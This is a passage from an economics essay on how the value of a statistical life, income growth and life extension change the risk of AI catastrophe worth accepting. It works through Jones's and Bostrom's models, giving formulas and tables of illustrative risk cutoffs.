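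Publication bias distorts the estimates further. In theory, riskier jobs should pay more and richer people should pay more for safety. A researcher who finds the opposite may suspect a mistake and not submit the result, or a journal may reject it. As a result, small, noisy studies get published mainly when chance has pushed their estimates up. When economists corrected 101 elasticities from earlier meta-analyses for this bias, the typical value fell to between 0.25 and 0.63. But nearly all of the underlying studies compare people or countries, so the correction can't settle how the value of life changes as incomes grow over time.

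The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in October 2025, is a meta-analysis of 277 studies with more than 4,000 estimates of the VSL. Four of the five main regressions in its chapter on *Potential VSL adjustment factors* give an income elasticity of 1.0 to 1.1. The fifth uses only changes over time within each country, which is the comparison Jones's argument needs, and gives 1.6. But its confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8, so it doesn't show whether the VSL rises faster or slower than income. Few countries have enough studies from different years, and only about 40% of the data could contribute to this estimate.

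Among high-income countries, the OECD estimates ranged from −0.6 to 1.5. The OECD also found that studies with newer data tend to report lower VSLs than older ones, after adjusting for GDP per person and valuation method. Better methods might explain the lower values, but the pattern is the opposite of what Costa and Kahn found.

### What governments assume

Government agencies need an elasticity to update their VSLs as incomes grow. According to Masterman and Viscusi, as of 2016 the US Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Transportation used 1.0, while the Environmental Protection Agency used a range from 0.08 to 1.0, with a central value of 0.4. In *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, another chapter of its 2025 report, the OECD advises governments to use 1, so that 2% growth in GDP per person raises the VSL by 2%. It suggests also testing 0.5 for comparisons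 among rich countries. In a sensitivity test, the January 2026 paper *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* uses 1.0 for high-income countries, 1.2 for middle-income countries and 1.5 for low-income countries. The 1.2 is based on expert judgement.

So governments in rich countries assume that the value of a year of life rises no faster than consumption. Agencies have reasons to choose a cautious round number, and their choice isn't independent evidence, because they rely on the same studies. But a government that followed its own guidance would not become more careful about a given risk just because its citizens had become richer.

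Regulators can also stop using the VSL. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that the change was part of a rule weakening pollution limits for power-plant turbines. The EPA argued that its earlier figures had made the benefits look more certain than they were. The Republic reported that, under President Biden, the agency had estimated that its proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

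Kip Viscusi, whose meta-analyses appear above, told Carrier Management (2026) that these air rules account for a dominant share of the lives that recent EPA regulation was expected to save. He called valuing those lives at zero "unprecedented". An EPA spokesperson told Bloomberg Law, in *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, that the agency still considers health effects. The law also requires it to set national air quality limits based on health alone, without weighing cost.

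The episode is weak evidence about the elasticity, because one administration changed its accounting and nothing suggests that Americans would now accept less money to breathe dirtier air. The Department of Transportation's VSL kept rising over the same period. But the episode does show that a rich country can loosen protection against death while its official value of life rises, which no model with an ideal planner would predict.

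### Health research and spending

Because direct estimates of the elasticity are so uncertain, Jones also looked for the shift of scientists and workers into life-saving that a high γ would cause. Several trends fit that prediction:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Health's share of US research spending | about 7% (1960) | about 25% (2007) |
| Health's share of research spending in a group of OECD countries | about 9% (1991) | 16% (2006) |
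| Medical equipment and drugs as a share of US patents | about 4% (1963) | more than 13% (1999) |

Health spending has also grown faster than income. Its share of GDP rose between 1971 and 2010 in all sixteen OECD countries that reported it for both years. In the United States, health consumption per person grew by 4.67% a year between 1950 and 2009, while other consumption grew by 1.84%. If the economy had already reached the long run of Jones's model, these rates would imply a growth drag of about 0.4, meaning that consumption was growing at 40% of its feasible rate. Jones called this only suggestive, because most research still goes to things other than health.

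The research figures are less precise than they look, because the US National Institutes of Health stopped publishing a total for health research in the early 1990s and Jones combined several surveys to extend the series. All of his series end between 1999 and 2010, so they can't show whether the shift has continued since.

The health sector is also a poor match for the model's life-saving sector. It includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements, which save few lives, and leaves out safer roads and fences around swimming pools. Jones said he offered the figures to show that the case in which growth slows may be relevant, not to test the model.

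Other causes, such as insurance, could have produced the same trends. Patients who pay only part of the bill use more care, which gives companies more reason to invent expensive treatments. Hall and Jones's point about different payment systems doesn't rule this out, because rich countries generally shield patients from most of the cost, whatever system they use. Ageing populations also need more care at any level of income, and Jones's spending figures aren't adjusted for age. Subsidies for research and care reflect political choices as well as what people would pay for themselves. Health's share of research can also rise because governments spend less on other research, such as defence.

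Slow productivity growth in health care could matter as much as any of these. If nurses and doctors can't treat many more patients per hour, while factories make many more goods, care becomes relatively more expensive, and its share of spending rises even if people get no more of it. We can't tell from the figures of 4.67% and 1.84% whether this happened, because Jones adjusted both kinds of spending with the same general price index. The figures show that Americans spent more on health, which the rising share of GDP already showed.

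With the official price indexes, health consumption grew by 3.10% a year and other consumption by 2.05%. This narrows the gap from 2.83 percentage points to 1.05. On these figures, only a little over a third of the original gap reflects more care, and the rest reflects higher prices. The growth drag would be about 0.66 instead of 0.4.

Jones had good reason to distrust the official indexes, which imply that productivity in health care has been falling. That is hard to believe given how much treatment has improved. Economists who accounted for better patient outcomes found that the real price of treating a heart attack fell by 1.1% a year between 1983 and 1994. If other treatments improved similarly, people are getting much more health care than the official figures suggest, and the larger gap is more accurate.

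A better test would change people's incomes without changing medicine, insurance or age. Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo came close by using changes in the price of oil, which made some counties in the southern United States richer or poorer. As Jones reports, they found that a 1% rise in income raised hospital spending by 0.7%. At that rate, health's share of income would fall as incomes grew. Jones replied that the income changes were temporary, so families might save much of the money, and local, so they would hardly affect which insurance plans were available. Both objections are fair, and they show how hard it is to isolate the effect of income over many decades.

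### Evidence on β and γ

Jones's upper estimate of β comes from two trends. Between 1960 and 2007, the age-adjusted US death rate fell by 1.2% a year, and real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.29. That is probably too high, because it counts the whole fall in the death rate as an effect of health spending, including any part that came from less smoking or safer cars. Hall and Jones allowed for other causes and found values from 0.10 to 0.25 for people between 20 and 80. On these estimates, γ has to be above a threshold between 1.1 and 1.3. But the estimates are for medicine, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much spending on AI safety lowers δ, the probability of a catastrophe.

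Estimates of γ vary much more, partly because γ determines three things in Jones's formula: how much people dislike risks to their consumption, how reluctant they are to let it vary from year to year, and how fast the value of life rises with income.

- **Gambles.** Hammitt and colleagues note that the lowest estimates of γ from risky choices are around 1 and that many are above 5. Jones adds that work on asset prices and labour supply points to values above 1, and often above 1.5.
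- **Saving.** People with a low γ readily put off consumption when interest rates rise. The traditional finding is that they hardly respond, which fits a γ above 1.3. But Annette Vissing-Jørgensen and Orazio Attanasio in 2003, and Jonathan Gruber in 2006, found responses large enough to put γ below 1.
- **The value of life.** With v at 6, an elasticity of 0.55 implies a γ of about 0.4, and Costa and Kahn's estimates imply 1.3 to 1.5.

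By the formula, people who dislike gambles enough to have a γ of 2 should have a VSL that rises more than twice as fast as their income, but hardly any comparison between people in rich countries shows that. One possible explanation is that people can change how much they work. Hammitt and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Mary Evans and Kerry Smith, who showed that the elasticity can then be lower than aversion to gambles would suggest. Or one parameter, γ, may not be enough to describe how people feel about gambling, saving and dying.

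Stock market evidence is a weak guide to how the value of life will change, and the direct estimates of the VSL deserve more weight. They centre on an income elasticity of about 1 but don't rule out a higher elasticity over time, mostly because so few people have measured it. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a year of life stays worth six years of consumption however rich people become, so growing richer gives them no reason to turn down a gamble they would accept today.

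## Why does the prospect of longer life first raise the AI risk worth taking?

People who expect to die within a few decades may reasonably accept a dangerous AI if it could give them far longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for very fast growth. For people whose flow utility has a ceiling, he found a few per cent, rising to more than 25 per cent if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate. This reason for taking risks applies whether or not the value of life rises faster than income.

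### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, a society can switch on an AI and later switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and brings a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics short, he lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at the start, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. If society starts at consumption c₀ and uses the AI for T years, its expected wellbeing is proportional to

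e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is the wellbeing from a year at the new level of consumption. The rule from the Russian roulette model, applied in very small steps, then tells society to stop when

v(c) = g / δ.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year. Society should then run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. Jones calculated how long that would take:

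| Curvature | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 1%, a planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending the human race. But if the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, below today's v of 6, and the same planner would never switch the AI on. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures. He deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI: 10%, five times the American average of the past 150 years.

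The model also assumes that the economy does not grow without AI. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) instead assumed 2% annual growth without AI and spread the risk over time. For a planner with a γ of 1.01, which is close to log utility, these changes cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15, which would lower the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

Lifespan cancels out of this rule, so to study the effect of longer lives, Jones needed a model in which AI could affect the death rate.

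### One chance to accept or refuse

In the second model, society either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it. The only danger is at launch, when the AI kills everyone with probability δ. If people survive, they get faster growth and perhaps a lower death rate. Jones (2025) calls this choice the "Oppenheimer Question" in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a 2023 talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), he said that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has enormous potential benefits as well as the power to destroy.

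Let U be the total expected wellbeing from a given future. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

This is the risk cutoff. If AI raises total wellbeing by a quarter, for example, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

For γ = 2, with today's consumption set to 1, total wellbeing per person alive today is

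U = 7 / (ρ + m) − 1 / (ρ + m + g).

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from now on. The second is what people lose by starting below it, and faster growth shrinks that loss. Jones sets ρ at 1% after deducting for births. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the death rate is 1%, so U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10% growth and the same death rate, U rises to 341.7, and the cutoff is 4.9%. If the death rate also halves to 0.5%, U rises to 458.0 and the cutoff to 29.0%.

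The November 2023 working paper gives these cutoffs for three values of γ:

| γ | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Infinite consumption, death rate 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The last two columns describe a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. With γ = 2, that raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because people growing richer by 10% a year would soon be close to the ceiling on utility anyway. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones said that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true for γ of 2 or 3, but not for log utility, where infinite consumption would justify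 any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

### Why extra years count for so much

With γ = 2, an average year of life is worth 6.5 without AI and 6.8 with 10% growth, and no year can be worth more than 7. Growth therefore adds only about 5% to total wellbeing. Halving the death rate raises the discounted number of years ahead by a third, from 50 to 67, and the limit on how much a year can be worth does not restrict that gain. An AI that halved the death rate and left growth at 2% would still justify a risk of about 26%.

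Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A medical advance adds years of life and a catastrophe takes them away, so people can compare the two directly, whereas extra consumption must first be converted into utility. In the simple model, a person's chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks, so a given risk of death matters equally whether it comes from cancer or from AI.

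Houlden extends the stopping rule to a case where running the AI also makes the population grow by a proportion n each year. The rule becomes v(c) = g / (δ − n), so the added lives offset part of the risk. With growth g of 10%, a yearly risk δ of 1% and n of 0.5%, the planner with γ = 2 would run the AI for 11 years, compared with 4.5 years without population growth.

Most of the effect of longer life survives in a formula that ignores consumption altogether. If m₀ is the death rate without AI and m₁ the death rate with it, the cutoff is

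δ* = 1 − (ρ + m₁) / (ρ + m₀).

With ρ at 1%, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% gives 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close once AI lengthens life. People with a higher γ care less about further growth, but they value the extra years just as much.

### From a quarter to 97%

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much higher cutoff with an even simpler calculation. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for arguing that humanity should take great care to avoid extinction, but in this paper he considers only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

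He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, he supposes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it lengthens the average remaining life if

(1 − δ) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom also allows life to get better as well as longer. If q₀ is the quality of a year without superintelligence and q₁ its quality afterwards, launching is worthwhile when

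δ < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀).

A smaller medical gain would still justify a large risk. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, with no change in quality, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. If each year were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

Jones and Bostrom use nearly the same formula, but Bostrom's simple model has no discounting, assumes a much larger fall in the death rate and starts from shorter lives. Jones's 1% death rate gives everyone another 100 years even without AI, far more than most people have left. The illustrative cutoffs below count only years of life, not gains in quality or consumption.

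| Remaining life without and with AI | No discounting | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 years | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 40 and 60 years | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| 40 and 1,400 years | 97% | 69% | 44% |

Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year gives almost no weight to the years after the first century or two, so the prospect of 1,400 years is worth much less to them. They would still accept a 44% risk of immediate death for it. Because lives are so short to begin with, only very steep discounting would lower the highest risk they would accept to a few per cent.

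The calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubled or ended immediately. In a later version of the model, he makes each added year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the cutoff for a doubling of life from 50% to 40%, so people would refuse the coin toss. The cutoff for 1,400 years falls only from 97% to 93%, and the curvature would have to be about 0.97 to bring it down to 10%.

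Bostrom presents the 97% as the result of a very simple model and warns that one paper probably can't analyse every side of the problem. The model allows only two choices, launching immediately or never, while his later models let society wait as the technology becomes safer. He also leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. His general conclusion, that people alive now would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, is "clear" in the working paper but only "plausible" in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

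### Counting a larger population

Caring more about the distant future might seem to make people more careful about extinction. In the 2023 version of Jones's model, it does so only if AI leaves the death rate alone. Jones lowered the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45% and recalculated the cutoffs for an AI that brings infinite consumption:

| γ | Death rate stays at 1%: before | After | Death rate falls to 0.5%: before | After |
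|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

The jump to more than 90% comes from how the model handles births. The model adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and it sets the number of births each year as a fixed proportion of the population. A lower death rate therefore makes the population grow faster forever. Once deaths are counted, the weight on each future year's wellbeing shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% with it. This makes the total weight of the future 11 times as large with AI, so a planner would accept a very high risk to get it. Nearly all of that gain goes to additional people. After 1,000 years, the population would be about 150 times as large as with the higher death rate.

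Jones replied to this objection with an example in which the population doesn't grow forever. The same number of people are born each year, everyone lives to a fixed age, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling the length of life then doubles total wellbeing and justifies a risk of up to 50%. But it also doubles the number of people alive at any time. If food, space or people's own choices kept the population constant, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who only added up those years would see no benefit in living longer, and with γ = 2 and 10% growth the cutoff would drop back to 4.9%.

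The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) points out that AI could also change the birth rate. If population growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, the post's cutoff for acceptable risk is 52% when the planner counts every additional person in full, 36% when the planner uses the logarithm of the population, and 8% when additional people count for less still. These figures are rough, because under the logarithmic rule the answer depends on whether one counts people singly or in billions. But they show that the method of counting people can matter more than the benefits of the AI.

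The 29% cutoff doesn't depend on a larger population. Someone who considers only people alive today, and discounts their future at 1% a year, gets the same figure because births play no part in the calculation. Without discounting, the cutoff is 52%.

Jones revised the model before publishing the article as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the revision, which Houlden summarised in April 2024, individuals discount their own later years at one rate, and the planner discounts later generations' lives at another. Setting the planner's rate to zero no longer pushes the cutoff towards 100%. Each generation still values a doubled life only a third more than an ordinary one, so the cutoff stays near 25% however many generations the planner counts.

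The figures in Jones's 2025 slides, which draw on the published article, fit this account. The cutoff is 33% for log utility and 2% or less for γ of 2 or 3, so the working paper's 4.9% for γ = 2 appears to have fallen. If AI halves the death rate, people with γ = 3 would still accept a 25% risk, "even if the social discount rate falls to zero". The large effect of longer life remains after the revision, and the cutoffs above 90% probably result from the earlier way of counting people.

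### Extinction and the people who come later

Both models, like the Russian roulette model, treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two shouldn't count equally, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

A society can recover from losing a tenth of its members, but not from extinction. Extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later and ends whatever people hoped would outlast them. A parent who would accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery might refuse the same risk if their children would die too.

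In his work on spending to reduce AI risk, Jones later suggested that a planner could add a separate term for the welfare of future generations. The size of that term can determine whether the gamble is worth taking. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and that future people would do equally well whether or not this generation took the gamble. The figures below are illustrations.

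| Value of future lives, relative to the remaining lives of people alive now | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 10 times as large | 3.6% |
| 100 times as large | 0.4% |

Some philosophers think the last row greatly understates the value of the future, since trillions of people might still be born. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that such estimates are often far too high, partly because they leave out the risks humanity would still face after surviving this one. Those later risks shorten humanity's expected future, so there is less to lose by dying out now.

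The table also assumes that future people lose nothing if society refuses this AI. If refusing meant that nobody would ever get the longer life the AI offered, later generations would lose too, and the cutoff would rise back to 29% however many of them there were. The cutoff therefore depends heavily on whether society can refuse now and build a safer system later, which neither Jones's second model nor Bostrom's simple one allows.

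In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future people for another paper. Bostrom considers that people care about one another, but argues that this concern mostly cancels out among those alive today. Haggstrom replies that he cares about people who haven't been born, and that the analysis leaves this out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, and people's answers might change if they thought of their own deaths as the alternative.

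Haggstrom's other complaint, that Bostrom ignores consent, is harder to answer with a better model. A developer who launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but an average gain in life expectancy doesn't show that they would.

### Whether AI would deliver the extra years

In these models, the death rate falls as soon as the AI succeeds. In practice, new treatments take years to test and longer to reach most of the world. For this reason, Bostrom doesn't expect AI systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths quickly, though he assumes much faster progress after a successful launch of superintelligence.

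Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI can speed up research only so far while people still must do some essential steps, so the large gains arrive late. The dangers may come sooner, because an AI that was superhuman only at writing software could still help someone hack a virology laboratory.

Doubts of this kind lower the cutoff but leave it well above the figure for growth alone. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, these are the illustrative results:

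| What the AI does to the death rate | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Halves it at once | 29% |
| Halves it after 30 years | 20% |
| Has a 50% chance of halving it at once | 19% |
| Has a 10% chance of halving it at once | 8% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 4.9% |

In the two rows with uncertain benefits, the chance of a catastrophe is the same whether or not the medicine works. Jones thinks medical success and catastrophic risk probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform medicine is also the kind most likely to threaten everyone, while a weaker AI might do neither. Evidence that AI could greatly extend life may therefore also be evidence that δ is high, so a higher cutoff doesn't by itself make a launch more acceptable.

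The extra years also count as a benefit of the AI only if people couldn't get them without it. If ordinary medical research could halve the death rate over the same period, the risky launch would add little except faster growth.

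## Once lives are long, is further AI risk harder to justify?

People who already have long lives have less reason to accept the risk of another dangerous AI, mainly because another AI can do less for them. Having more years to lose adds little to the case for caution when the danger comes all at once and the reward lasts for life. In that case, extra years raise the reward in the same proportion as the loss, so the highest acceptable risk hardly changes.

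### What a longer life is worth

For a person who consumes the same amount every year and faces a constant death rate, the expected wellbeing from the rest of life is

u(c) / (ρ + m).

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles this total without discounting, but adds only a third at the earlier discount rate of ρ = 1%. The illustrative table below converts several life expectancies into an equivalent number of years lived today.

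| Life expectancy | No discounting | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 200 years | 200 | 67 | 29 |
| 400 years | 400 | 80 | 31 |
| 1,400 years | 1,400 | 93 | 33 |
| No ordinary death at all | unlimited | 100 | 33 |

At a discount rate of 1%, someone who could never die of ordinary causes would have only twice as much to lose as someone with a life expectancy of a century. At 3%, they would have only a third more to lose.

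Murphy and Topel valued the gain in longevity over the twentieth century. A 30-year-old American man could expect another 34.9 years at the start of the century and 46.2 at the end, nearly a third more. They estimated that the extra years were worth about $1 million and that all of a person's remaining life at that age was worth about $7 million, so nearly a third more years had raised its value by only about a sixth. The added years come late in life, so their value is discounted more heavily, and in Murphy and Topel's model poor health reduces it further. A treatment that kept people young would remove the loss from poor health.

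A longer-lived person should still pay more now for safety. If yearly consumption is $40,000 and v is 6, as in Jones, and ρ is 1%, someone with a life expectancy of 100 years would pay about $12,000 to avoid a single 0.1% chance of death. Someone with a life expectancy of 200 years would pay $16,000, and someone with 1,400 years would pay $22,400.

These calculations assume that people have as much to spend in each added year as in the years before. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, studied people who must spread a fixed amount of wealth over however long they live. If a person with $4 million had to make it last 200 years instead of 100, their consumption would fall to $20,000 a year. With γ = 2 and no discounting, they would then pay only $10,000 to escape the 0.1% risk, compared with $24,000 before, because they would be less able to spare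 the money even though they had more years to lose. Longer lives therefore lead people to spend more on safety only if their incomes last as long as they do.

### Surviving one danger to meet another

Just as progress against heart disease makes progress against cancer more valuable, a cure for ageing would make preventing an AI catastrophe more valuable. A catastrophe would take at most 20 years from someone who will die of ageing in 20 years, but it could take centuries from them if ageing were cured.

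In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) used this idea to criticise how governments and international agencies judge health programmes. An agency that vaccinates children against measles usually counts only the measles deaths it prevents. But parents whose children are safe from measles have more reason to protect them from everything else, so the programme may also reduce deaths from other causes. In an earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) looked for this effect in the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. They reported finding it in causes of death that had no biomedical link to the targeted disease and were connected to it only through people's behaviour.

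Their theory went further. Since nobody can die twice, they argued, people won't waste money on a danger that would strike only after something else had killed them, and will spend so as to make the various dangers equally pressing. Chang objected that this works only if people know when each danger would strike. If they don't, every danger shortens life expectancy, and reducing any of them helps. With constant death rates, life expectancy is

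1 / (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + ...),

where each term is the yearly death rate from one cause. Chang thought it plausible that preventing one cause makes people invest more in preventing the others, but showed that it doesn't always follow. Prevention costs money that people could have spent on living better. If two kinds of prevention don't reinforce each other strongly enough, people who spend more on one may spend less on the other.

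By Chang's formula, a yearly AI risk would reduce life expectancy by a larger percentage in a society where people no longer aged. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, for as long as people use it. If the ordinary death rate is 1%, this risk lowers life expectancy from 100 years to 91, a loss of 9%. If people would otherwise live 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses for life after successful superintelligence, the same risk lowers life expectancy to 583 years, a loss of 58%. AI would then cause more than half of all expected deaths.

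In one version of Chang's model, the death rate from each cause is inversely proportional to what people spend on preventing it. The best plan then divides the money in proportion to the danger that remains from each cause. On these figures, AI safety would deserve 9% of all spending on prevention in the first society and 58% in the second. (Nobody knows whether spending on AI safety works in this way.)

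Discounting weakens the contrast considerably. At ρ = 1%, the yearly AI risk reduces the value of life by 4.8% in the society with a 100-year life expectancy and by 8.5% in the society with a 1,400-year life expectancy, because discounting gives little weight to most of the lost centuries.

When the danger strikes also matters. The 18% rise that Murphy and Topel found in the value of further health progress was for all causes of death together, and individual causes differed widely:

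| Cause of death | Increase in the value of further progress |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia and influenza | 24% |
| Stroke | 23% |
| Heart disease | 22% |
| Cancer | 18% |
| Suicide | 10% |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 8% |
| Homicide | 7% |

The value of preventing diseases of old age rose most. Longer lives mean that more people survive to face a stroke, and that those who avoid one live longer afterwards. Homicide and road accidents often kill the young, who were likely to reach that age even without longer lifespans, so only the extra years afterwards add to the value of preventing these deaths. A catastrophic AI launch expected within a few years is like homicide in this respect. A danger that would persist for centuries is more like stroke, and life extension would raise the value of preventing it far more.

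### Do people with more years ahead pay more?

Nobody alive today expects to live for centuries, so the closest evidence comes from comparing people of different ages. If only the number of years left mattered, the VSL would fall steadily from youth onwards.

Wage data show a different pattern. In *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, Aldy and Viscusi used the risk of death on the job for each worker's age group rather than an average for all ages. For the year 2000, they put the VSL at $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62. The youngest workers had a VSL well under half that of the middle group, even though they had the most years ahead of them.

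Comparing workers of different ages in a single year also mixes the effects of age and generation, since 60-year-olds and 20-year-olds grew up in different times. When Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for this, the curve of VSL by age became flatter and peaked at $7.8 million at age 46. The value of a single year of life also rises and falls with age, so the number of remaining years can't alone explain why the VSL does.

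Young people may have a low VSL even with a long and prosperous life ahead, because they can't yet spend the money they will earn later. In theory, the VSL should decline steadily with age if people can borrow and insure themselves freely, but it may rise at first if they can't.

The decline later in life fits the idea that people with fewer years ahead pay less for safety, but the evidence is less consistent than these figures suggest. In a working paper, Aldy and Viscusi put the VSL of a 60-year-old at $2.5 million to $3 million, less than half that of workers aged 30 to 40. The lost years alone would explain a somewhat smaller drop, since 60-year-old Americans can still expect more than half as many further years as 40-year-olds. Aldy and Viscusi (2007), in *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, reviewed the labour-market research and found conflicting results in earlier studies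 on whether the VSL rises or falls with age, while more refined studies found that it rises and then falls. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 studies that asked people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. The results were split on whether older people would pay less, and where they would, the size of the difference varied widely.

So the number of years left probably affects what people will pay, but income and access to money can outweigh it. The data also can't separate having few years left from other features of old age, such as poor health and retirement. Life extension would break the links between age and these features, since a healthy 200-year-old might have a job and another two centuries ahead.

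### When the length of life cancels out

Suppose medicine has done all it can, and a further AI would only make people richer. At launch it kills everyone with probability δ. If it doesn't, consumption rises permanently from c to c′. Launching is worthwhile if

(1 − δ) · u(c′) / (ρ + m) > u(c) / (ρ + m).

The same ρ + m appears on both sides, so it cancels, and the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − u(c) / u(c′).

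With γ = 2, doubling today's consumption raises flow utility from 6 to 6.5 and justifies a risk of up to 7.7%. For people who are already ten times richer than today's average, another doubling justifies a risk of only 0.7%. Both limits are the same for someone with 40 years left and someone with 1,400.

This is consistent with the larger sums that longer-lived people would pay to escape a 0.1% risk, because those were single payments. If people paid instead by giving up a fixed share of their consumption for the rest of their lives, the share would be about 0.6% for everyone. Someone with 1,400 years ahead would pay more in total because they would pay for longer. A permanent rise in consumption is likewise worth more in total to people who live longer, because they benefit from it for longer.

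The cancellation fails if the danger lasts as long as the benefit, and longer life then becomes a reason for caution in its own right. Suppose the AI doubles consumption but could kill everyone in any year of use. Without discounting, and with γ = 2, someone with a life expectancy of 100 years would accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,200 a year, while someone with 1,400 years would accept no more than 1 in 16,800. Both would give up one-thirteenth of their expected lifetime wellbeing, but the person with the longer life would face the risk for many more years. With ρ at 1%, the annual limits are 1 in 600 and 1 in 1,120.

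It is also a reason for caution when AI only speeds up gains that people would have received anyway. In Jones's model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI, so ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on flow utility. The AI gets them there sooner, and somebody who will live for many centuries has less need of the head start. For γ = 2, the cutoff for an AI that brings infinite consumption and no medical benefit is

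δ* = [1 / (1 + v(c))] · [(ρ + m) / (ρ + m + g₀)],

where g₀ is the rate of growth without AI. The first fraction is 14.3% when v is 6, and it would be the whole answer if the economy never grew by itself. The second lowers the cutoff, and lowers it further as people live longer. At ρ = 1%, the cutoff is 7.1% for a life expectancy of 100 years and 5.0% for 1,400 years. Without discounting, it drops from 4.8% to 0.5%. Jones notes that as ρ + m approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and even a singularity isn't worth any risk at all.

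But longer life can also favour taking a risk. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect people from other threats, such as new biological weapons and war. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and a successful launch would end them. Without discounting, that benefit alone would justify a launch risk of up to 9% for people who would otherwise live 100 years, and up to 58% for people who would otherwise live 1,400. With ρ at 1%, these limits fall to 4.8% and 8.5%. A society that has ended ageing would lose much more to a lasting danger than people do today, so it has more reason to accept a one-time risk to end that danger.

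### A second gamble

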